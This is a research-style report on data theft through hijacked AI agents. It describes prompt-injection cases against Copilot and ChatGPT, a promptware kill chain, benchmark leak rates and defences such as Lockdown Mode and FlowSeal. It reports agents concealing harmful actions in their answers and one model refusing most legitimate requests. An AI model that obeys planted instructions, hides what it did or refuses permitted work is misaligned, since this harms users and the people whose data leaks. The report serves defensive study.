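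Microsoft has not published how many of the later attempts succeeded because of the emails and how many because of guessed passwords. By March, it had found no evidence that the group had compromised the systems Microsoft hosts for customers. But it confirmed that the group had used the emails to try to gain further access. In the Drift case, the clearest evidence is only that the thieves were looking for credentials.

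An assistant with access to a company's mail can read the same kind of messages. An attacker who hijacks one employee's assistant would usually learn less than Midnight Blizzard did, but might still find a password a customer had sent, especially if the employee works in technical support.

### CoSnitch

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a flaw of the same name in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer AI assistant. If a user clicked one link, an attacker could make the assistant read the accounts the user had connected to it, and could then take the data. Depending on the accounts connected, this could include the user's emails, files, calendar and past chats with Copilot.

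This would have given an attacker most of the information in the table above. In Varonis's tests, the connected mailbox contained passwords and password reset links. A calendar can show whom the victim is about to meet and where. An attacker could also learn which accounts Copilot could read.

United Nations University compares one click on the wrong link to an account takeover. The comparison fairly describes how much the attacker could read, but someone who takes over an email account can usually also send messages from it, and Varonis focused on extracting data. The comparison is more accurate if the stolen emails include a working password or reset link, because the attacker may then be able to take over the account it belongs to.

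Varonis found another weakness that could help a later attack without revealing any data to the attacker. When a user asked Copilot to summarize a web page, the page could plant false information in Copilot's permanent memory. In one example, Copilot then told the user that a known security flaw posed no risk. A user who believed this might not install the fix, leaving the flaw open to an attacker.

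Copilot's own explanations of how it worked helped the researchers find CoSnitch. They reported the flaw to Microsoft in December 2025, and the final fix came about eight months later, on 18 August 2026 (Kantra, 2026, *Microsoft patches a Copilot flaw that let one click steal your data*). The fix for Reprompt, the earlier flaw in Copilot, took less time. Varonis has seen no evidence that criminals used CoSnitch.

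### When does reconnaissance happen?

Security specialists often divide an attack into a series of stages, called a kill chain, so they can look for ways to stop it at each one. In a well-known version by the defence company Lockheed Martin, the first stage is reconnaissance, when the attacker studies the target before trying to get in.

Brodt and colleagues propose a different order for attacks on AI systems. They use the word "promptware" for prompts that work like malicious software, and give their kill chain seven stages:

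1. **Initial access:** The attacker's instructions enter the model's prompt.
2. **Privilege escalation:** They get the model to do something it would normally refuse.
3. **Reconnaissance:** They get the model to find out what it can reach.
4. **Persistence:** They survive into later sessions.
5. **Command and control:** The attacker sends new instructions.
6. **Lateral movement:** The attack spreads to other agents, users or programs.
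7. **Actions on objective:** The attacker gets what he wanted, such as data or money.

Reconnaissance comes after entry here because the attacker's prompt instructs the model to do it. Someone who plants text on a public website may not know which agent will read it. Once an agent reads it, the text can get the model to check which files, tools and databases are available, and the attack can continue from there. An attacker who has already chosen a product can usually plan every step in advance, so this stage is optional.

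Brodt and colleagues applied this scheme to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. By their count, 22 covered at least four stages and none covered more than five. Reconnaissance appeared in only one, an August 2024 demonstration that ended with changes to a database. The attacker there typed the prompt himself, so none of the indirect injections they examined included reconnaissance.

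This could mean that such reconnaissance is rarely useful, or it could reflect the choice of cases. Most were demonstrations by researchers, who typically choose a product and study it before they attack, so they already know where their prompt will land. A criminal who plants text widely and waits for any agent to read it would have more use for this stage. Brodt and colleagues also found no defences designed for it, though some measures aimed at other stages, such as limiting the agent's tools, would also reduce what an attacker could discover through a prompt.

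The thefts described above fit this order only in part. At Cloudflare, the attackers did most of their reconnaissance after they got in, as Brodt and colleagues would expect, but people did it over several days, rather than a prompt doing it within one session. The CoSnitch researchers learned how Copilot worked before they built their attack, which fits Lockheed Martin's order better. Midnight Blizzard used emails it had stolen to prepare its next attempts, so the final stage of one attack provided the reconnaissance for another.

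Brodt and colleagues' reconnaissance stage covers only what a prompt reveals about the system it has entered, so it leaves out this last use of stolen information. They class information that leaves the system as data exfiltration, which is part of the final stage. Reprompt, for example, could reveal a user's personal details, but their table lists no reconnaissance for it. They do recognise that one attack can start another when the attacker manages to run his own code, and the same reasoning applies to a stolen password. They also present the stages as an aid to thinking and accept that attackers may skip or combine them, so these cases call for adding to the scheme more than reordering it.

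Brodt and colleagues suggest that an application is less risky if an attacker can get instructions into it but cannot make them persist, spread or trigger harmful actions. A read-only agent without a memory largely fits that description. But if the agent reveals the password to a payment system, the attacker can use it to do harm there, and an assessment of the agent alone would miss that harm.

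## How common are these leaks, and how serious next to a wrongful action?

Nobody knows how often attackers steal data through AI agents. Researchers can measure how often an attempt succeeds in a test, and security companies sometimes report what criminals are working on, but neither gives the number of thefts. Some tests include both leaks and forbidden actions, so they can still help compare the two.

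### Leaks and forbidden actions in the same contest

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers the clearest comparison. It describes a public contest in spring 2025 in which almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models, for prizes totalling $171,800. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios and sorted them into four categories, including confidentiality breaches and prohibited actions. In one successful attack, an assistant looked up another patient's medical records and disclosed them.

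Contestants could attack by typing to the agent directly or by planting text in material it would read. The table shows their average success rate.

| Category | Typed directly | Planted text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality breaches | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Prohibited actions | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| All four categories | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

Overall, attempts to make the agents leak information succeeded slightly more often than attempts to make them take a wrongful action, but only because leaks were easier to get when the attacker typed to the agent directly. When the attacker planted instructions in text the agent would read, which is the danger for an assistant that reads strangers' mail, actions succeeded more often. The difference is modest and may come from the scenarios, since the organisers wrote different ones for each category and some were probably harder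 than others.

### Newer tests

The models in that contest are now old. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested five newer ones in OpenClaw, an agent that can use a person's email, chats, files and web browser. The agent had live test accounts and a real cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The planted text was meant to make it do one of five things. Two were leaks, by emailing an outsider either a summary of the inbox or information about wallet files. The other three were actions: switching off the computer's firewall and security updates, running an unknown program, and transferring cryptocurrency.

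Attack success rates ranged from 10.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attacks that arrived by email, as they would for the analyst's assistant, succeeded 2% to 20% of the time. Zhao and colleagues group results by how the text arrived, not by its goal, but we can estimate the rates for leaks and actions with Claude Opus 4.6. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded against it, 15 came from group chats, where every attack worked. Six of those 15 were leaks and nine were actions. Depending on what the other three were, leaks succeeded 9% to 13% of the time and actions 9% to 12%.

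This near tie mostly reflects one weakness in OpenClaw, which passed group messages to the model as if its owner had written them. Once the model took a message for the owner's request, it made no difference whether the request was for a leak or an action.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports lower success rates from a contest with 13 models. Contestants made about 272,000 attempts, and success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To succeed, an attack had to do harm and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. The researchers consider these rates an upper bound for a single exchange, because contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But a real attacker can keep trying, and contestants eventually beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

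Several tests from autumn 2026 measure leaks alone, and their results depend heavily on what they count:

- **Retrieving or disclosing.** In *SwarmLeak* (2026), attackers in workplace group chats tried to get protected information out of agents that had instructions to keep it confidential. When a single attacker tried, the model GLM 5.2 retrieved protected information in 64.3% of runs but disclosed it in only 0.6%.
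- **Any inappropriate sharing.** *AgentCIScope* (2026) asks whether information went somewhere that did not suit its context, which is a broader standard than theft. Agents using GPT-6 Astra leaked something in 45.0% of tasks and agents using Grok 4.6 in 88.1%, although both completed more than 95% of the ordinary work.
- **Passwords only.** Every model in *CredLeakBench* (2026) gave some login details to the wrong recipient. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 31.2% of the time when the task called for logging in, and 1.8% of the time when it had to decide for itself. But in the second case it also refused 88.3% of legitimate requests, so its low leak rate came largely from doing very little.

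We can't tell from these figures whether current models leak data more easily than they take wrongful actions. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) scores attacks on integrity and confidentiality separately, using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. But its attacker controls one of several agents that share a task, so we can learn little from its results about an agent that reads planted text. Two of the five integrity attacks worked every time the task reached the attacker's agent, because that agent could write the answer itself.

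### What is known of criminal use

In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents with these attacks. This is evidence of intent and makes future thefts more likely, but it does not show that anyone has lost data.

News coverage can make criminal use look more common than it is. The headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) called ReLeak a "campaign" to steal data from victims. The "hackers" were Cato's researchers, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) repeats Cato's statement that it knew of no real attacks. Microsoft likewise found no evidence that anyone had misused SearchLeak, according to The Next Web.

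How much we can infer from the lack of reported data thefts depends on how often victims would discover and report them. If they report only 5% of thefts, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that 20 thefts would all go unreported. Fraudulent payments are easier to spot. If victims report 90% of those, the chance that two would both go unreported is 1%.

The 5% and 90% are only illustrations, but they show why a lack of reports is better evidence about payments than about leaks. It is still some evidence about leaks. If each theft has a 5% chance of coming to light, the chance that 100 thefts would all stay hidden is about 0.6%. We can therefore be more confident that there has been no large wave of thefts than that there have been none.

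### How the standard score ranks a leak

Security teams commonly rate flaws from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. The published figure is usually the base score, which reflects the "reasonable worst case" across the places where people use the product, according to FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*.

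The base score combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much harm it does. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the following formula for a flaw whose harm stays within one security boundary:

```
exploitability = 8.22 × attack route × complexity × privileges × user interaction
harm           = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
impact         = 6.42 × harm
score          = exploitability + impact, up to a maximum of 10
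```

C, I and A stand for the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability (whether people can still use the system). Each is 0 for no harm, 0.22 for low harm and 0.56 for high harm. The final score is rounded up to one decimal place.

One example is a flaw that an attacker can exploit over a network (0.85), with low complexity (0.77), no privileges (0.85) and no action by the victim (0.85). It does high harm to confidentiality and no other harm.

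- Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887.
- Harm is 0.56, so impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595.
- The sum is 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5.

If the victim has to click a link, the last factor in the exploitability line falls from 0.85 to 0.62, which makes exploitability 2.835 and the score 6.5. The victim loses the same data, but the attack is harder to carry out.

The score rises if a flaw in one component harms something that a different security authority controls. A flaw in a sandbox is a good example. For these flaws the formula calculates impact differently and multiplies the total by 1.08:

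```
impact = 7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.56 − 0.02)^15 = 3.993
score  = 1.08 × (3.887 + 3.993) = 8.510, which rounds up to 8.6
```

These results match the scores of the Copilot flaws described earlier.

| Type of flaw | Exploitability | Impact | Score | Same score as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak, click needed | 2.8 | 3.6 | 6.5 | SearchLeak |
| Leak, no click | 3.9 | 3.6 | 7.5 | EchoLeak's lower score |
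| Leak across a boundary, click needed | 2.8 | 4.0 | 7.4 | ReLeak's sandbox flaw, at first |
| Leak across a boundary, no click | 3.9 | 4.0 | 8.6 | ReLeak's sandbox flaw, revised |
| The same, plus low harm to integrity | 3.9 | 4.7 | 9.3 | EchoLeak's higher score |

The table may also explain why sources disagree about SearchLeak's score. Expert Insights gave the US database's score as 7.5, but The Next Web reported that the database and Microsoft both list 6.5, with the same ratings. The formula gives 7.5 if somebody leaves out the click.

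ReLeak's scores fit the table too, although other combinations of ratings can produce the same numbers. If the table is right, the increase from 7.4 to 8.6 means that the scorers first assumed the victim had to do something, then decided otherwise. This is a judgement call, because the victim did not have to open the email but did have to ask Copilot a question.

EchoLeak's score of 9.3 cannot come from a leak alone, because the formula gives at most 8.6 to a flaw that harms only confidentiality. Microsoft probably also counted a small harm to integrity, which would give exactly 9.3. The 7.5 on Intruder's page counts neither that harm nor a crossed boundary. Adding the boundary raises the score by 1.1, and adding the harm to integrity raises it by another 0.7.

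### What the score says about reading and acting

The formula gives confidentiality and integrity the same weight. If an attacker could change every record but read none, with no click and no boundary crossed, the flaw would also score 7.5. If the attacker could both read and change every record, it would score 9.1. Making an agent read-only therefore lowers the worst case by this measure from 9.1 to 7.5, which is still in the "high" band (7.0 to 8.9).

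A leak alone cannot reach the "critical" band of CVSS, which starts at 9.0. Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical on its own scale, as The Next Web notes, even though its CVSS score of 6.5 is only medium. A security team that prioritizes fixes by CVSS score might address such a flaw later than Microsoft's rating would suggest.

### What the score leaves out

The base score barely reflects the data's value. Confidentiality has only three levels, so a flaw that exposes a fund's trading plans can get the same score as one that exposes a company's lunch orders.

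An organisation can partly correct this by calculating its own score. If confidentiality is especially important to it, the formula multiplies the 0.56 by 1.5. For the flaw that scores 7.5, impact rises to 6.42 × 0.84 = 5.393, and the score becomes 9.3. If confidentiality matters little, the multiplier is 0.5 and the score is 5.7. The investment fund and a company with nothing confidential to protect would be right to treat the same flaw very differently, but the published score can't reflect this because it has to serve everyone who uses the product.

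The score also leaves out later harm. The version 4.0 specification of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* excludes damage to an organisation's reputation. The version 3.1 formula has no term for what an attacker later does with stolen information, such as logging in to a payment system or trading ahead of the fund. A wrongful payment does most of its harm at once, so the score understates the severity of leaks more than that of wrongful payments.

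The base score also doesn't measure how likely an attack is, so a flaw that no criminal has used can score higher than one that criminals use every day.

### Can the damage be undone?

A company can often reverse a wrongful action. It can restore deleted files from a backup, turn a firewall back on, and sometimes recall a payment. It cannot reverse a leak, because the attacker has already read the data. It can make a stolen password useless by changing it, but it cannot do the same for a medical record.

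Some actions are permanent too. A cryptocurrency transfer like the one in LivePI usually can't be reversed without the recipient's cooperation. Some leaks do little lasting harm because the information soon goes out of date.

The theft of private data should count as irreversible, because a secret may be impossible to protect once an agent has looked it up. Contests run by the AI testing company Gray Swan include it among "irreversible harmful actions", together with destroying data and making unintended payments, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Safety advice, however, tends to link irreversibility with actions. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, recommends asking the user to confirm "high-stakes or irreversible actions". Developers could easily take this to mean payments and deletions,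 and let the agent read anything without confirmation.

### Who notices, and who pays?

A wrongful action changes something, so the victim has a chance of noticing it, though the agent's answer may not reveal it. In one scenario from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the planted text got an assistant to mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. When Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out a harmful action, its answer met the contest's standards for hiding the action about 53% of the time, compared with about 24% for Claude Opus 4.5.

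Even then, the user in that scenario will find out when the deadline passes, whereas a leak may go unnoticed because it leaves the mailbox unchanged. If the attacker uses what he learned, the victim may have no reason to connect the later harm with the assistant.

Whether anyone notices an attack also affects how quickly the company fixes the flaw behind it. After a fraudulent payment, the customer complains and the company looks for the flaw. If nobody notices a leak, the flaw stays open until a researcher finds it.

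Leaks and wrongful actions also harm different people. A wrongful payment usually hits the account holder first, who has good reason to pursue it and may get a refund. A leak can harm people who never chose to use the agent, such as a patient whose home address is in the records or a customer who once emailed a password. The Frontier Model Forum treats security as a shared responsibility of developers, companies that deploy agents, tool providers, the sites that agents visit, and users. That list does not include people who merely appear in the data, and they cannot change the agent's permissions. The person who controls those permissions may lose nothing if other people's information leaks.

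### The case for treating read-only as good enough

Making an agent read-only prevents much of the worst damage, even if its model fails to resist injections. In LivePI, an agent unable to change settings, run programs or transfer money could not have carried out any of the three harmful actions. Both leaks depended on sending an email, so a ban on sending would have stopped them too. Attackers would have looked for other ways to get the data out, but an agent with fewer tools has fewer of these to block.

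Supporters of this view can also point out that reading a secret is several steps away from harming anyone. In SwarmLeak, GLM 5.2 retrieved protected information about a hundred times as often as it disclosed it. An attacker who obtains something still has to understand it and find a use or a buyer before it goes out of date. Most people's mail and accounts contain little that would justify this effort, but an attacker can benefit from stealing anyone's money.

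Stricter limits make an agent less useful. An email assistant is merely less convenient if it cannot send email, but useless if it cannot read it. If an organisation will accept only one restriction, a ban on acting removes a lot of risk for a small loss of usefulness. The lack of known thefts is also weak evidence that such leaks are rare.

### The case against

The main objection is that people consider a read-only agent safer because it cannot act, and then give it more to read. Robinhood's customers, for example, let an agent trade in one account but read all of them. Each extra source makes a leak more damaging, and preventing the agent from acting does not offset this.

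Leaks are also closer to wrongful actions in frequency and severity than they look. In the 2025 contest, planted text caused leaks in about 30% of attempts and forbidden actions in about 37%, so agents were only slightly better at resisting leaks. CVSS gives the same weight to serious harm to confidentiality and to integrity, and it leaves out most of what makes a leak worse, including how the attacker later uses the data.

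Most people's secrets are not worth much to a stranger, but an attacker doesn't need to know in advance whose secrets are valuable. He can send the same email to thousands of people and keep whatever comes back, and victims who notice nothing will not warn the others.

How convincing each case is depends on the agent. For an agent that sorts newsletters and receipts, a ban on acting probably removes most of the risk that matters. The ban does much less for the analyst's assistant if data can still get out, because rivals would pay to see the fund's positions.

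## What reduces the leakage, and at what cost?

The most reliable ways to reduce leaks are to give an agent less to read and fewer ways to send data out. They work even if an attacker hijacks the agent, but they take away features the user may want. Instructions and filters take away less, but attackers get past them more easily.

### Reading less

An agent can't leak what it hasn't read, so the analyst could limit her assistant to one mail folder, or to last night's messages instead of the past year's. If she receives 80 messages a day, a year of mail is about 29,000 messages, any of which might contain a password or a colleague's trading plan. A one-day limit won't keep an attacker out, because he can send a new email tonight, but it greatly reduces what he can steal.

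The fund can also give the assistant less detail. To find messages that matter for the largest positions, the assistant needs the companies' names but not the number of shares. If a list of ten names leaks, a rival learns what the fund owns but not how much.

Many products let an agent read only what its user may see. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes this rule for agents in Chrome Enterprise, Google's browser for businesses. The rule stops employees from using an agent to open files they have no right to see. But Copilot had the same limit in the attacks described earlier, which still exposed data that the victim was allowed to read. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that its browser agent becomes a "higher-value target" as it helps users with more of their work.

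Narrow limits make the assistant less informed. If it can read only one day of mail, it can't notice that a company's latest message contradicts one the company sent in March. Somebody also has to update the limits as the analyst's work changes.

### Separate sessions

A user can also keep private and untrusted material in separate sessions. One session reads strangers' mail and web pages, and another reads the holdings but nothing from outside. An instruction in a stranger's email then never reaches the session that reads the holdings.

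However, neither session can compare the mail with the holdings, which the analyst needs every morning. The separation also fails if she pastes an answer from the first session into the second, because the answer may contain planted text. Memories shared between the sessions can cause the same problem.

### Checking links before the agent opens them

If an agent has to read both private data and untrusted content, its developer can try to block the channels through which data could leave. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, considers these channels by far the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to remove without making an agent much less useful.

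Before ChatGPT automatically opens a page or loads an image, OpenAI checks the exact address against a list of public addresses. A separate program builds this list by crawling the public web without access to anyone's conversations, so an address on it is unlikely to contain a user's secrets, and ChatGPT can open it. For any other address, OpenAI either tells ChatGPT to try another site or warns the user before ChatGPT opens it.

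OpenAI gives two reasons why a list of trusted sites, though simpler, is not enough. Many trusted sites can forward a visitor to another address, which an attacker may control. A strict list also produces frequent warnings, and people learn to click through them without thinking. OpenAI's own check still produces some warnings, because some websites ask the company not to catalogue them, and OpenAI then asks users to confirm every link to those sites.

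Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* says the check is a significant improvement but can still leak small amounts of information. The check also protects only the OpenAI products that use it, and the company left an earlier version out of its Mac and iPhone apps.

The check does not hide the user's interests either, because the address of a public page contains no secret and so passes.

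### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI introduced a stricter setting, Lockdown Mode, for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. In *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the company recommends it for people at high risk, such as executives and security teams, and says most users don't need it.

Lockdown Mode limits the features that a hijacked ChatGPT could use to send data out, but it does not stop prompt injections from reaching ChatGPT. The following table is based on OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*.

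| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only | Up-to-date news and prices |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web | Charts and photographs from websites |
| Deep Research and Agent Mode | Off | Long research tasks and work on websites |
| Code made in Canvas, a workspace for writing and programming | No network access | Programs that use live data |
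| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse | Convenience, since the user has to upload them |
| Finances (personal accounts) | Unavailable | Answers based on linked bank and investment accounts |

Browsing stored copies also keeps a website's owner from seeing that the analyst is reading it, because the request never leaves OpenAI's network. But old pages are of little use to an investor who needs this morning's news.

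Willison welcomed the mode because its restrictions do not depend on an AI model's judgement, which an attacker could influence. He also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

Lockdown Mode leaves saved memories and file uploads unchanged. It also does not switch off every connected app in workplaces that manage their own accounts, so administrators have to choose which ones to allow. OpenAI advises administrators not to let Lockdown Mode users even read from untrusted apps. It rates reading from a trusted app as a medium risk, because secrets are less likely to leak through the app itself, but the app can still supply secrets that leak by another route.

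OpenAI does not guarantee that ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode will keep data from getting out, and researchers have already bypassed it. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported in November that a flaw had let chat data leave while the mode was on. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* describes the exposed data as the user's entire chat history. According to Duggan's *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (2026), the security company Check Point found the flaw and OpenAI fixed it on 18 September. Check Point then confirmed that the fix worked.

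A setting that switches off exits therefore blocks only the exits its maker listed. The same was true of the network block on Copilot's sandbox. Lockdown Mode still removes many known routes, so an attacker has to find a new one.

### Cutting a sandbox's network

Lockdown Mode does not affect Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own network settings. A developer can give Codex internet access, for example to look up documentation, and can limit that access to chosen websites and certain types of request.

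Limiting the types of request the agent can make mainly protects integrity, because even a "safe" request can carry a secret in its address. Limiting which websites it can reach does more to prevent leaks, provided that none of the approved sites will pass data on to an attacker. Cutting the connection completely is safer still, but then the agent cannot look up documentation or download software the project needs.

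### Chrome's lists of sites

A browser agent needs web access, so Google's design limits which sites it can use for each task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two lists of sites. The agent may read sites on the first list, and may also click and type on sites on the second. A separate checking function, which receives no untrusted web content, decides which sites are relevant to the task.

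Suppose the analyst asks the agent to read company news and add the dates of results to her online calendar. The news site goes on the read-only list and the calendar on the read-write list. Her bank is on neither, so a hijacked agent could not read her balance, even if she is logged in. The calendar is the only site where it could type what it had read. Chrome also restricts addresses written by the model to known public ones, much as OpenAI does.

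The lists protect less if a site on the read-write list is open to the public. For example, if the task includes posting on a forum, a hijacked agent could post private information there. The lists may also cause the agent to miss relevant content that a page loads from an unlisted site.

Parker acknowledged that Google's first version tracked only the read-write list, so it had no separate limit on reading. Berschadski's August 2026 account describes a limit to relevant sites but does not distinguish between reading and writing.

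Independent tests suggest that the early protection was incomplete. Browsers normally prevent one website from reading another's data. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined seven browsers with AI agents in January and February to see whether an agent could be used to get around this. They demonstrated data theft between websites on ChatGPT Atlas. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also met the conditions for such a theft, if an injection succeeded.

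Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger protection, but their agents could do less. The most restrictive designs gave the model only limited information about a page, in a fixed format. The products may have changed since, but the trade-off remains, because an agent that can use any page the way its user can is also able to carry data between pages.

### Tracking private data

Information-flow control, the approach behind CaMeL and FIDES, lets an agent keep the channels it can send data through and blocks only the data that should not leave. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested one such system, FlowSeal.

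Their attacker does not plant hidden instructions. He deals with the agent openly, as a colleague or relative might, and tries to get information about someone else. In one example, a woman wants to know her ex-husband's medical diagnosis from an agent that holds his records. FlowSeal handles such a request as follows:

1. Each sensitive record has a label with its owner and the people who may receive it.
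2. Software keeps track of the records the agent has read and of anything it writes from them.
3. When the agent tries to send or share something, the software checks the recipient. It allows approved recipients and refuses blocked ones.
4. If the recipient is unknown, a second model compares the message with the protected records and answers only "safe" or "blocked". It does not see the conversation.

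The agent cannot skip the last two steps, even if the attacker has convinced it that the request is harmless. Shim and colleagues prove that protected information reaches an unapproved recipient only if the second model makes a mistake.

Three new attacks were tested in 105 scenarios, with three runs of each. The first disguised the request as joint work on a document. The second got the agent to reveal facts through what it left unchanged, without writing anything secret. The third separated the request from the place where the agent disclosed the information. The table shows the share of sensitive items that leaked and two measures of usefulness.

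| Defence | Disguised as joint work | Revealed by omission | Split between two places | Ordinary tasks completed | Permitted sharing completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to check consent | 31.8% | 54.7% | 13.3% | 75.9% | 63.2% |
| A stricter consent procedure | 52.2% | 75.6% | 43.8% | 44.7% | 66.6% |
| A model that screens outgoing messages | 62.2% | 54.2% | 63.9% | 25.1% | 85.6% |
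| FlowSeal | 0.5% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 72.4% | 32.7% |

FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% across all the attacks tested, including older ones. It completed almost as many ordinary tasks as the best alternative. It took 37% longer than an undefended agent and raised the cost per run from 9.2 to 10.9 cents.

The last column shows a larger drawback. In these runs, the owner of the data would have agreed to share it if asked, but with FlowSeal only about a third of the information reached the person who needed it. The agent asked for consent less often than it did with the other defences. An assistant that withholds information people are entitled to is frustrating, and users may switch the protection off.

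The second model is hard to replace. When the researchers swapped it for a rule that blocked everything to unknown recipients, leaks stayed low, at 1.3%, but the agent completed none of the ordinary tasks. When they let everything through instead, the agent completed 79.4% of tasks and leaked 24.9% of the sensitive items.

Shim and colleagues left prompt injection and traffic analysis out of their study. They argue that newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, resist injection better. But GPT-5.6 Sol still fell for some injections in the test Anthropic commissioned.

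FlowSeal also lets tools that read data run without checking where the request goes. This is reasonable for opening an email, but a web search or page visit can carry data out. To protect a read-only agent, a developer would have to treat web search and page visit tools as ways of sending data.

### Instructions and filters

The easiest defence is to tell the model to keep a secret. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested how well this works by asking agents to summarise a web page after giving them a dummy secret and a written policy against sending it anywhere except one trusted server.

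The researchers ran each test with a clean page and with a poisoned page, which contained planted instructions. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent kept the secret with the clean page and leaked it with the poisoned one. The tools only recorded what the agent tried to send, so nothing left the computer.

The first tests used ten kinds of plainly worded attack. The next tests used eight versions of one kind, most of them reworded to make the leak look like a routine part of the task.

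| Model | Plainly worded attacks | Mostly reworded attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.0% | 27.5% |

Two of the reworded attacks worked on GPT-4o every time, but a developer who had tested only the plain versions would have concluded that it was safe. Because the exact wording mattered so much, the averages depend on which versions the researchers happened to write. They also tried 13 new ways to disguise the leak, and none worked in 130 runs.

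The written policy made little difference. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 31.9% of runs with the policy and 38.1% without it. The leak rate had differed by more than that between two repetitions of the same test with the policy (40.0% and 31.9%), so the improvement may be due to chance. Rahman and Kim conclude that the model treated the planted instruction as part of its task, rather than overcoming a reluctance to reveal the secret.

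A broader policy, which listed forbidden behaviours and banned passing on the secret "in any form", stopped every leak in 120 runs. Removing that phrase but keeping the list raised the leak rate to 48.8%. This defence is hard to trust because it depends so heavily on a few words.

A separate model used as a filter for planted instructions caught all 80 poisoned pages and flagged no clean ones, but the researchers had told it exactly what to look for. OpenAI reports that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising one can be as hard as recognising a lie.

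Another filter searched outgoing data for the secret. It worked on secrets in their original form but often failed on ones the agent had disguised. In a test that included disguised secrets, the filter reduced leaks only from 56.7% to 50.0%. An improved version stopped every disguise its makers had planned for but missed one they had not anticipated.

Rahman and Kim also compared several defences on an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B, using the mostly reworded attacks.

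| Defence | Attacks that leaked the secret |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Putting web text in a separate input | 38.8% |
| SecAlign, which trains a model to resist injections | 32.5% |
| Allowing only approved destinations | 0% |
| Splitting the agent into a planner and a reader | 0% |

The first three results come from single runs, so the differences between them may not mean much. Restricting the agent to approved destinations prevented leaks by definition, since it could send data only to the trusted server, but this also blocks legitimate requests to other sites. The split agent follows the dual-LLM pattern, so only the planner has the secret and only the reader processes the page. It still produced a good summary in nine of ten clean tests, but ten is a small sample, and summarizing is an easy case because the planner can work without the page's contents.

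Rahman and Kim advise developers to restrict where data can go, or to keep secrets away from the part of the agent that reads untrusted text. Lan and colleagues found that blocking unapproved destinations protected a secret better than a standing instruction did.

The models in this study are old, and each agent made only one decision per test, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. When the researchers tried three of the reworded attacks and one other on ChatGPT, it leaked nothing in 48 attempts. They could not tell whether this was due to a different model, a filter or something else. Newer models may also need cleverer wording. An attacker can keep changing the wording, but that won't get past a server that refuses the connection.

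### Three ways to set up the analyst's assistant

The analyst wants to know each morning which overnight messages matter for the fund's largest positions. She could set up her assistant in any of the following ways.

| Setting | What the assistant can use | What it protects | What can still go wrong | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | Last night's mail and the names of the ten largest holdings, with plain-text answers and no web, code, files or memory | Mail and holdings, even if a message hijacks the assistant | A message can make it give a false answer | Live news, clickable links and older mail |
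| Split | Last night's mail from outside the fund and the web, but not the holdings | The holdings and colleagues' messages | The mail it reads can leak, and websites can see its visits | Answers that depend on knowing the holdings |
| Connected | Mail, full holdings and the web, with checks on links and labels on private data | Private text that the assistant tries to copy into a search or message | Small leaks, labelling mistakes, and searches that reveal her interests | Speed, some legitimate searches and time spent on approvals |

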